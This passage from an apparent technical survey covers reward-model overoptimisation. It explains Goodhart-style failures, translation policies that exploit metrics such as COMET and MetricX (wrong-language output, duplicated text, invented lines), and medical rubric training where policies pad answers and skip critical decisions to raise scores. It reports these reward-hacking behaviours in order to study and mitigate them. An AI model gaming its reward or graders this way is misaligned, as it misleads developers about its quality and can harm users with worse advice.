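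Transfer worked best when the fields were close. Wu and Choudhury took English pairs from a Reddit forum for legal advice and translated some into Korean. A reward model trained only on the English pairs scored 60% on the Korean ones. DIAL raised this to 68%, almost the 69% reached with Korean labels. A harder test used ratings of short fragments of students' arguments to judge full essays. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, far below the 0.86 reached with labelled essays. The tests used a small model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger one might transfer more without DIAL.

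Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target field is at most the error in the source field plus a term that grows with the distance between the two fields. But the proof assumes that the same true reward applies in both, and alignment cannot supply a standard that the source lacks. They also describe how DIAL could fail. If the source task is to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruits, and the target task is to pick the fruit out of a group of vegetables, the model could align the two groups and still learn only to avoid fruit. Similarly, a developer who uses everyday health preferences for clinical work might get a model that favours reassurance where a doctor would want a warning. A small set of expert-labelled pairs from the target field would reveal such a mistake before training begins.

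## Why does training against a specialised reward model go wrong?

Expert-labelled pairs can reveal a reward model's mistakes before training begins, but only on the kinds of answer that the experts saw. During training, the policy starts to write other kinds as it moves towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. The score may then keep rising while the answers get worse. This overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

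A more accurate reward model gives better results as long as its errors are random. Training goes wrong when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn, and small expert datasets make such patterns more likely. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have trained reward models on detailed human ratings for years.

### When the errors are random

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt vary in true quality, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model gives each answer

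score = true quality + error

where the error is normally distributed, averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. A specialised model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a general model's has one of 2. Each model picks the best of 16 answers.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The general model's scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or 2.24, so its chosen answer scores 3.95 on average. Only 1/5 of that score reflects true quality, because the variance of quality is 1/5 of the total variance, so the average true gain is 0.79.

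| Standard deviation of the error | Pairs ordered correctly | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 (specialised) | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 2 (general) | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Choosing answers with the general model raises the reward score twice as much as choosing with the specialised one, but improves true quality only half as much. Sampling more answers doesn't close the gap. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the general model reaches a true quality of 1.45, less than the specialised model reaches with 16 answers. This is the basic case for specialised reward models, and it shows why developers can't compare reward models by how much their scores rise.

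In this example, answers with higher scores are better on average, so selecting for score never lowers average quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same formula and notes that it cannot explain the paper's experiments, in which true quality rose and then fell. The errors of real reward models must therefore break the example's assumptions.

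### Errors that a policy can exploit

Many of a reward model's errors are systematic, so the policy can learn a habit that raises its score on every prompt. It can't learn such a habit from random errors, which differ from answer to answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an OpenAI story about a GPT model trained against a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, and the policy learned to steer every text towards a wedding.

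Errors can also be rare but enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compare light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 receives 100 undeserved points. A policy that gives such answers one time in 100 raises its average score by about one point, at a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.036. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a divergence of at least 0.5. If one answer in 100 million receives 10,000 undeserved points, a divergence of 0.0008 is enough for the same rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors make the score heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, without giving better answers.

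They examined two open general reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring, but their guarantee of good outcomes also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed. MetricX, one of the main translation metrics, scores from −25 to 0, so its failures must have other causes.

Finally, errors can grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops helping. They think this kind of error caused most of the decline in their experiments.

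### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring the decline with human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, as Go and colleagues did later. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's answers.

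Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's flaws make it fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward in best-of-N peaks at 1 when d is 2, which by the usual formula means about 147 samples. At d = 4 the answers are no better than at the start. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so in practice the decline would never begin. The team chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

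Larger reward models had a smaller β, while policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline.

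These curves come from GPT-3-era models. The experiments also used a stand-in for human judgement, which cannot reveal cases where the human labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, and today's policies are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### The particular risk of small expert datasets

When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models in these experiments hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point, more data raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference, so a developer can't make up for a shortage of expert labels by training on them for longer.

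The threshold of 2,000 does not always hold. Modern language models contain much more knowledge than older ones before reward training starts, and the GRAM reward model did well on summaries after fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs. Expert-chosen features can also limit overoptimisation. But many expert datasets have only a few thousand pairs, so reward models trained directly on the text probably have more exploitable flaws than a general model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

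Narrow coverage in the training data may matter even more. Experts tend to label competent answers, because the starting policy writes competent answers and few developers would pay a specialist to label obviously bad ones. The reward model learns which of two sound answers is better, but may never learn that an answer in the wrong language is worthless. A test set from the same source also lacks such bad answers, so the reward model can score very well on it even if it would misjudge them.

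### Translation metrics as reward models

For decades, researchers scored translations mainly with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU gives too little credit to good paraphrases and can overlook a single wrong word that reverses the meaning. Newer metrics are language models fine-tuned on human ratings. These ratings include direct assessment, in which a person scores a translation from 0 to 100, and MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark each error and its severity. The usual MQM penalties are 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

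COMET and MetricX are families of such metrics. COMET's developers trained one version on direct assessments, then fine-tuned it on MQM data to make a second. MetricX is built on a language model that covers 101 languages, and its scale follows MQM, with 0 for a perfect translation. Some of these metrics need only the source text and the translation, without a reference. They are attractive as reward models because a developer can train on any text in the source language.

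Using learned metrics as rewards has improved translations. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation systems against BLEURT, a metric trained to predict first other automatic scores and then human ratings. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% in all four language pairs. BLEU fell, but human judges found the translations tended to convey the meaning better and leave out less.

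*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used xCOMET, a version of COMET that marks errors, to reward each word separately. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations. Compared with supervised training alone, the word-level reward raised the average score given by one translator from 64.5 to 66.9 and by the other from 54.2 to 56.1. They gave the human reference translations average scores of 76.0 and 60.0, respectively.

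The professional penalties did not work well as rewards. In English-to-French translation, training with the MQM penalties for each word gave a score of 85.97 on another version of COMET, about the same as supervised training alone (86.01). A gentler scale, with 8 points for a correct word and 4, 2 and 1 for words in minor, major and critical errors, gave 87.17. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the MQM scale's abrupt changes in reward, which make learning unstable. A scale can therefore match experts' standards accurately and still need adjusting before a policy can learn from it.

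In that study, word-level training lowered chrF, which measures overlapping runs of characters, by about seven points in both directions between English and French, even as BLEU rose slightly. This may be a warning sign, but the translators judged only German, so nobody checked whether the French translations had got worse.

### Rising rewards and worse translations

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained policies against metrics that score a translation without a reference translation. For each source sentence, the policy generated eight translations and was trained on the one the metric scored highest. With COMET as the reward, three of the four combinations of policy and language group showed overoptimisation. The reward rose throughout training while BLEURT, which was not used in training, fell, in one case from the start.

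COMET, the metric, made obvious mistakes. It scored "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky", the correct translation of a Chinese phrase, at 2.84. A version that added invented advice, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58 even though the task was to translate into English. Such outputs were rare at first, but each one that won a comparison became a training example and made more of them likely. Late in training, their number could rise sharply.

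To address this, the team rejected any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. The table gives average BLEURT scores on the final tests. The high-resource languages are English, German and Chinese, and the low-resource pairs are Ukrainian with English and Ukrainian with Czech.

| Policy and languages | Before | COMET as reward | COMET with the two checks |
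|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The checks prevented a collapse in the last row and made little difference in the second, where the policy had not gone wrong. Professional translators compared the LLaMA-2 policy trained with the checks to the policy before reward training. They rated the trained policy's translations better or equally good 92.5% of the time from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they are mainly evidence that the training seldom made translations worse. The checks cannot detect invented content of a plausible length, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

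### Bad translations that MetricX scores well

More recent metrics have similar flaws. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of a policy's bad translations of an English sentence about USA Gymnastics, which should have been in Chinese. MetricX scored a Korean translation at −2.36, an English paraphrase at −3.08 and a Chinese version with an invented ending at −2.05. All three count as good translations on this scale, where a single major error subtracts 5 points.

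A small Qwen model learned to exploit another flaw in MetricX by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it receives any reference as text after the translation. Liu and colleagues think the metric treated the second copy as a reference that the translation matched perfectly. Larger policies did not learn to do this.

Liu and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. First, any output in the wrong language receives −25. Second, a translation receives a bonus of 20 times the F1 score for how well its words correspond to those of the source. If a ten-word sentence becomes a ten-word translation with nine matching words, F1 is 0.9 and the bonus is 18. If the policy pads the same translation to 20 words, F1 falls to 0.6 and the bonus to 12.

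They trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter policy, with each version of the reward. The table reports spBLEU, a form of BLEU that works across many languages, averaged over translations from seven widely used languages.

| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens (reference: 62) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
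| MetricX and the language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX, the language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |

Training against MetricX alone ruined the policy. Adding the language check solved the most obvious problem, but the translations were still too long and spBLEU stayed below its starting value. Adding word matching as well brought their length close to the references' and raised spBLEU above that value. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human judges preferred the final policy's translations to the original's in 42% of cases and saw no difference in 34%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the final policy's in 51% and saw no difference in 39%.

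The bonus fixed one problem but created another. It encouraged sentences that mix two languages, because words copied straight from the source count as excellent matches. The first language detector often missed these sentences, so the team added a second one that finds the foreign words and excludes them. Each check removes one known flaw but may introduce another, and developers can only write checks for flaws that someone has noticed.

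### Retraining the reward model during training

Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on Chinese video subtitles for Bilibili. They trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The reward model ordered 99.5% of pairs correctly, but when they trained the policy against it, the reward kept rising while the policy began adding lines that were not in the source.

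The reward model's accuracy was so high because the two sets of translations were easy to tell apart. It had learned to recognise the original Qwen model's style of mistake. Once the policy changed, it made new kinds of mistakes that weren't in the reward model's training data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the policy's translations and GPT-4o's own first narrowed and then widened again.

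In each round of the RIVAL method, the current policy translates the source texts, and the reward model trains to score these translations, along with some older ones, below GPT-4o's. The policy then trains against the updated reward model. GPT-4o judged the results on a scale where its own translations scored 4.00. COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference translation.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | COMETKiwi |
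|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| Original reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.5 |

After one round of retraining, the policy went from worse than simple imitation to better. After the second, the GPT-4o score fell while the COMETKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking alone doesn't constrain the policy enough, because a reward model can learn to tell two translators apart without learning which differences matter. Xia and colleagues had the same problem with fiction when they paired human stories directly with machine-written ones.

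Li and colleagues tried to anchor the reward by having the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score. On a standard set of English-to-Chinese translations, BLEU had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1 over two rounds of retraining when the reward model only ranked translations. With BLEU prediction added, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. Only the COMETKiwi result is independent evidence, because BLEU was now part of the reward. They did not report the same test on subtitles, where the problem had appeared.

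Gao and colleagues estimated that, in general, retraining adds βd log k to the true reward if a policy covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each additional stage adds less than the one before. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In a specialist field, each round also requires new expert labels, unless a stronger model can stand in for the experts, as GPT-4o did here. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper method, in which the reward model also takes the policy's internal states as input and so adapts as they change.

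### Can an ensemble catch the errors?

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. The developer can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

The benefit depends on how far the models share their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J models as

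σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

where σ is the standard deviation of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models. Take the general reward model from the first example, whose error has a standard deviation of 2. Alone, it gained 0.79 in true quality from the best of 16 answers. Five such models with independent errors would gain 1.32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they gain only 0.92, and no number of extra models can take the figure above 0.96.

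Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, and worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake. Ensembles of specialised reward models are especially likely to share mistakes, since a field may have only one set of expert labels to train them on.

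Disagreement between the models is not a reliable warning sign either. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. MetricX and xCOMET shared such an error on the Korean translation of the gymnastics sentence. MetricX gave it −2.36 and xCOMET gave it 97.9 out of 100, so a developer who relied on their agreement would have accepted it with confidence.

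### What a KL penalty can prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't change the true reward the policy reached at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses a KL penalty still needs other evidence of the distance at which true reward peaks.

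The penalty is also weakest against mistakes that the starting policy already makes. LLaMAX wrote in the wrong language 7.7% of the time before training, and raising that to 92.4% requires a KL divergence of only about 2.1. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.01, so the penalty could be as low as 0.02, which is small compared with rewards that their training method rescales to a standard deviation of 1 for each prompt. If the starting policy had made the mistake once in a million outputs, reaching 92.4% would have required a divergence of about 13. A stronger penalty would have slowed both the collapse and any improvement. Fixing a policy's common errors before training against a reward model may therefore do more good than strengthening the penalty.

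### Choosing a measure to hold out

A held-out metric, one that the policy never trains against, can show when to stop training, but it can also miss the same errors as the reward model. In He and colleagues' worst case, BLEURT fell by 18 points, which revealed the failure, while reference-based COMET, also held out, rose from 71.2 to 73.6 on the same translations. They suggest that COMET, like the reward model, failed to detect that the output was in the wrong language, and they note that most open translation metrics were trained on overlapping sets of human ratings.

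The best held-out measure works differently from the reward, even if it is cruder. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of their word-matching bonus because it is a fixed rule that does not share the learned metrics' flaws. As they raised the weight from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7 while MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. A developer who trusted the learned metrics would have chosen a much lower weight. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking an ensemble against two outside measures of different kinds, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge, because the errors of a single imperfect measure can be mistaken for errors of the ensemble.

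People still have to read the answers. He et al. identified the flaws in COMET by examining its highly scored mistakes, and some mistakes, such as a translation in Korean that should be in Chinese, are obvious to anyone. Developers in other fields could have experts read a sample of the highest-scoring answers at intervals during training, while there is still time to correct the reward. The experts also need the prompt and any source material, because they can't spot a fluent but invented line of dialogue without comparing it with the original.

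## Why can a medical rubric score rise while the answers get worse?

A rubric is also a proxy for answer quality, so a policy trained against one can raise its score without improving its answers. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out qualities that matter. The score is also usually a sum of points for separate criteria, so a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Several experiments in 2026, mostly in medicine, tried to separate these causes. Language models judged nearly all the answers, and the size of the reported damage depends heavily on which model did the judging.

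### Credit that an answer did not earn

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, written by language models. They trained the model twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so a gap between the panel's score and the training grader's comes from the grading and not from the rubric. They did not use the panel's marks in training.

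On answers from the original model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate to track changes during training. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but did not 25 training steps earlier. If the newly credited criteria are worth 40 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 26 of those points, the rate is 65%.

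| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A larger policy did not help. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the grader makes no more mistakes, because fewer of the new credits are genuine once the policy stops improving. This explains part of the rise here. With the weak grader, the panel's medical score rose from 24.6% to about 38%, then slipped to 36.0%. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.6%. Judged against a rubric, the second half of training with the weak grader brought no improvement, but the policy still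 ended better than it started.

The panel is not a perfect standard either. On about 3,200 medical judgements that experts had also made, its members reached macro F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel did, some of its 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The two training graders differed by only four points on these answers, which came from GPT-4 models that had never trained against either grader, but the gap became large in training.

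Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the answer only implied the required point, or stated it without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it mentioned the right topic or a related idea without making the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent some of these mistakes, though it also gives the policy more small criteria to earn credit for.

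### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it never indicated when to stop. Marking every checkpoint with three leading models would reveal the peak but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no grader. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

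gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal works because the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. Even before training, it scored 75% on the medical rubrics when they were in its instructions and 25% when they weren't, presumably because many criteria state the facts an answer needs.

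Stopping at the right time would have saved a lot of computation but made the answers only slightly better, since the panel's score fell only about two points from its peak. The gap also measures closeness to the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a problem with the rubric itself.

### What the rubric leaves out

Better grading did not make the answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three judges compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

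The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts, which the policy had not trained on.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
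| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. About 90% of the weight goes to criteria such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor, and less than 9% goes to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are very easy to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

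The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts. The prompts themselves are a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics, because the policy's answers to these prompts grew less, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoidance, but this can't explain the smaller decline because the policy never trained on them and the judges did not use them for these ratings.

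As an answer to a given prompt met more inclusion criteria, it tended to contain more wrong claims, but only because it made more claims. The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the criteria met. The fall in factual correctness therefore has to be read alongside how it was judged. The judges were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable in medicine, where one false claim can do harm, but it counts against long answers even if each sentence is as reliable as before.

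The overall rating fell less with the strong grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria causes much of the problem, even if the criteria are sound. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling a parent to get urgent care. A reply that omits this advice but meets three easier criteria, such as reminding the parent to give fluids, loses 1/30 of the reward and gains 3/30. The policy gets the same reward for the reminder as for the urgent care advice, although the reminder is far easier to get right.

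The team trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score their answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. Coverage measures how well an answer meets HealthBench's criteria for that specific question. Appropriateness measures how well it meets physicians' consensus criteria, which cover whether the reply gets the decision right for this user. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

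One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

The team could see the incentive before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the 0.3 and 0.9 changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

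Appropriateness also fell when other models judged the answers, but the size of the fall varied. With Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, it fell 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. With GPT-5.6-luna, it fell 19 points, from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches physicians' judgements on these criteria nearly as well as one physician matches another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), so it is fairly certain that appropriateness fell, but not by how much.

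### Scoring the criteria in groups

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. Each group becomes a short description with a weight, and a reply gets that weight only if it meets everything in the description. The reward is the weight of the groups the reply satisfies divided by the total weight.

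Each description ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group however good the rest of the reply is. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency fails if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent.

The earlier example of a six-week-old baby with a fever had three criteria, worth +10 for urgent care, +5 for warning signs and −8 for suggesting aspirin. Suppose the first two form one group with a weight of 15, and a second group, with a weight of 8, requires the reply not to suggest aspirin. The total weight is 23.

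| Reply | Criteria added up | Criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and warning signs | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent care only | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Warning signs only | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0.35 |
| Urgent care, but suggests aspirin | 0.13 | 0 |
| Warning signs, but suggests aspirin | 0 | 0 |

When the criteria are added up, a policy that never mentions urgent care can still earn 0.33 by listing warning signs. When the criteria are grouped, the list adds nothing to a useless reply's score. Grouping also ranks a useless reply above a dangerous one, which the original formula did not do. If a failure clause required the advice on urgent care to come early, a complete reply that gave it late would drop from 1 to 0.35.

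A drawback of grouping is that a reply advising urgent care without listing the warning signs now earns no more than one that says nothing useful. The score also depends on which criteria are grouped together. If the aspirin criterion were grouped with urgent care instead, a reply that lists the warning signs and recommends aspirin would score 5/23, or 0.22, despite the dangerous advice.

The change in incentives follows from a simple formula. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, then

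gain from always meeting a criterion = (group's weight / total weight) × chance that the rest of the group holds

compared with never meeting it. If the policy recommends urgent care in 20% of replies, always listing the warning signs is worth 15/23 × 0.2, or 0.13, compared with 0.33 when the criteria are added up. The same list becomes worth up to 0.65 once the policy reliably recommends urgent care.

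### How much grouping recovers

The team compared ProRubric with several simpler changes, using the 4-billion-parameter policy. Each score is an average over three training runs, except the original model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria added up, plus one for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
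| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the usual method and also improved coverage. But in medicine, having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked equally well, and Gunjal and colleagues had also found that method slightly better than adding up verdicts. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

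The experiment also gives some support to the missing-criteria explanation. Adding one criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Grouping the existing criteria raised it by 8.9. Combining the extra criterion with ProRubric raised the score further, so the two remedies seem to fix partly different problems. The comparison favours the extra criterion, though, because it covers much the same qualities as the physicians' criteria.

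Length alone explains little of the fall. Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but didn't restore appropriateness. The answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, though, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with short answers.

Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the original model's. The formula still adds up the scores of different groups, so extra material can still raise the total. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. A KL penalty of 0.01 raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 48.0 and shortened its answers to 4,900 characters, but lowered coverage to 30.5. With the usual reward, the same penalty hardly improved appropriateness.

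The team also tried a much simpler method, which improved both measures. They fine-tuned the original model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. The resulting model had about the same coverage as ProRubric and an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than the original model's. However, its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's hardly changed. Imitating expert answers had worked badly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, so the result may depend on the quality of the answers. Still, using a rubric to select good examples gives the model much less opportunity to exploit the rubric's flaws than training against it for hundreds of steps, so developers should try this first.

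### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A coverage reward, like recall in a search engine, measures how much of the wanted material appears and ignores how much else comes with it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of precision, the share of sentences in an answer that are both necessary and correct.

Their method, FORK, starts by splitting the answer into sentences. A grader then identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion that the answer meets supplies one credit, divided equally among its sentences, and the grader sets the minimum credit that a sentence needs to count as necessary. If five sentences repeat the advice to see a doctor, each gets only 0.2 for it. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is correct. The reward is

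(1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Suppose a ten-sentence answer covers 70% of the rubric and seven of its sentences are necessary and correct. With β at 1, the reward is 0.70. If the policy pads the answer to 25 sentences, of which eight are necessary and correct, coverage might rise to 80%. Precision would fall to 0.32 and the reward to 0.46, although a coverage reward would have favoured the longer answer.

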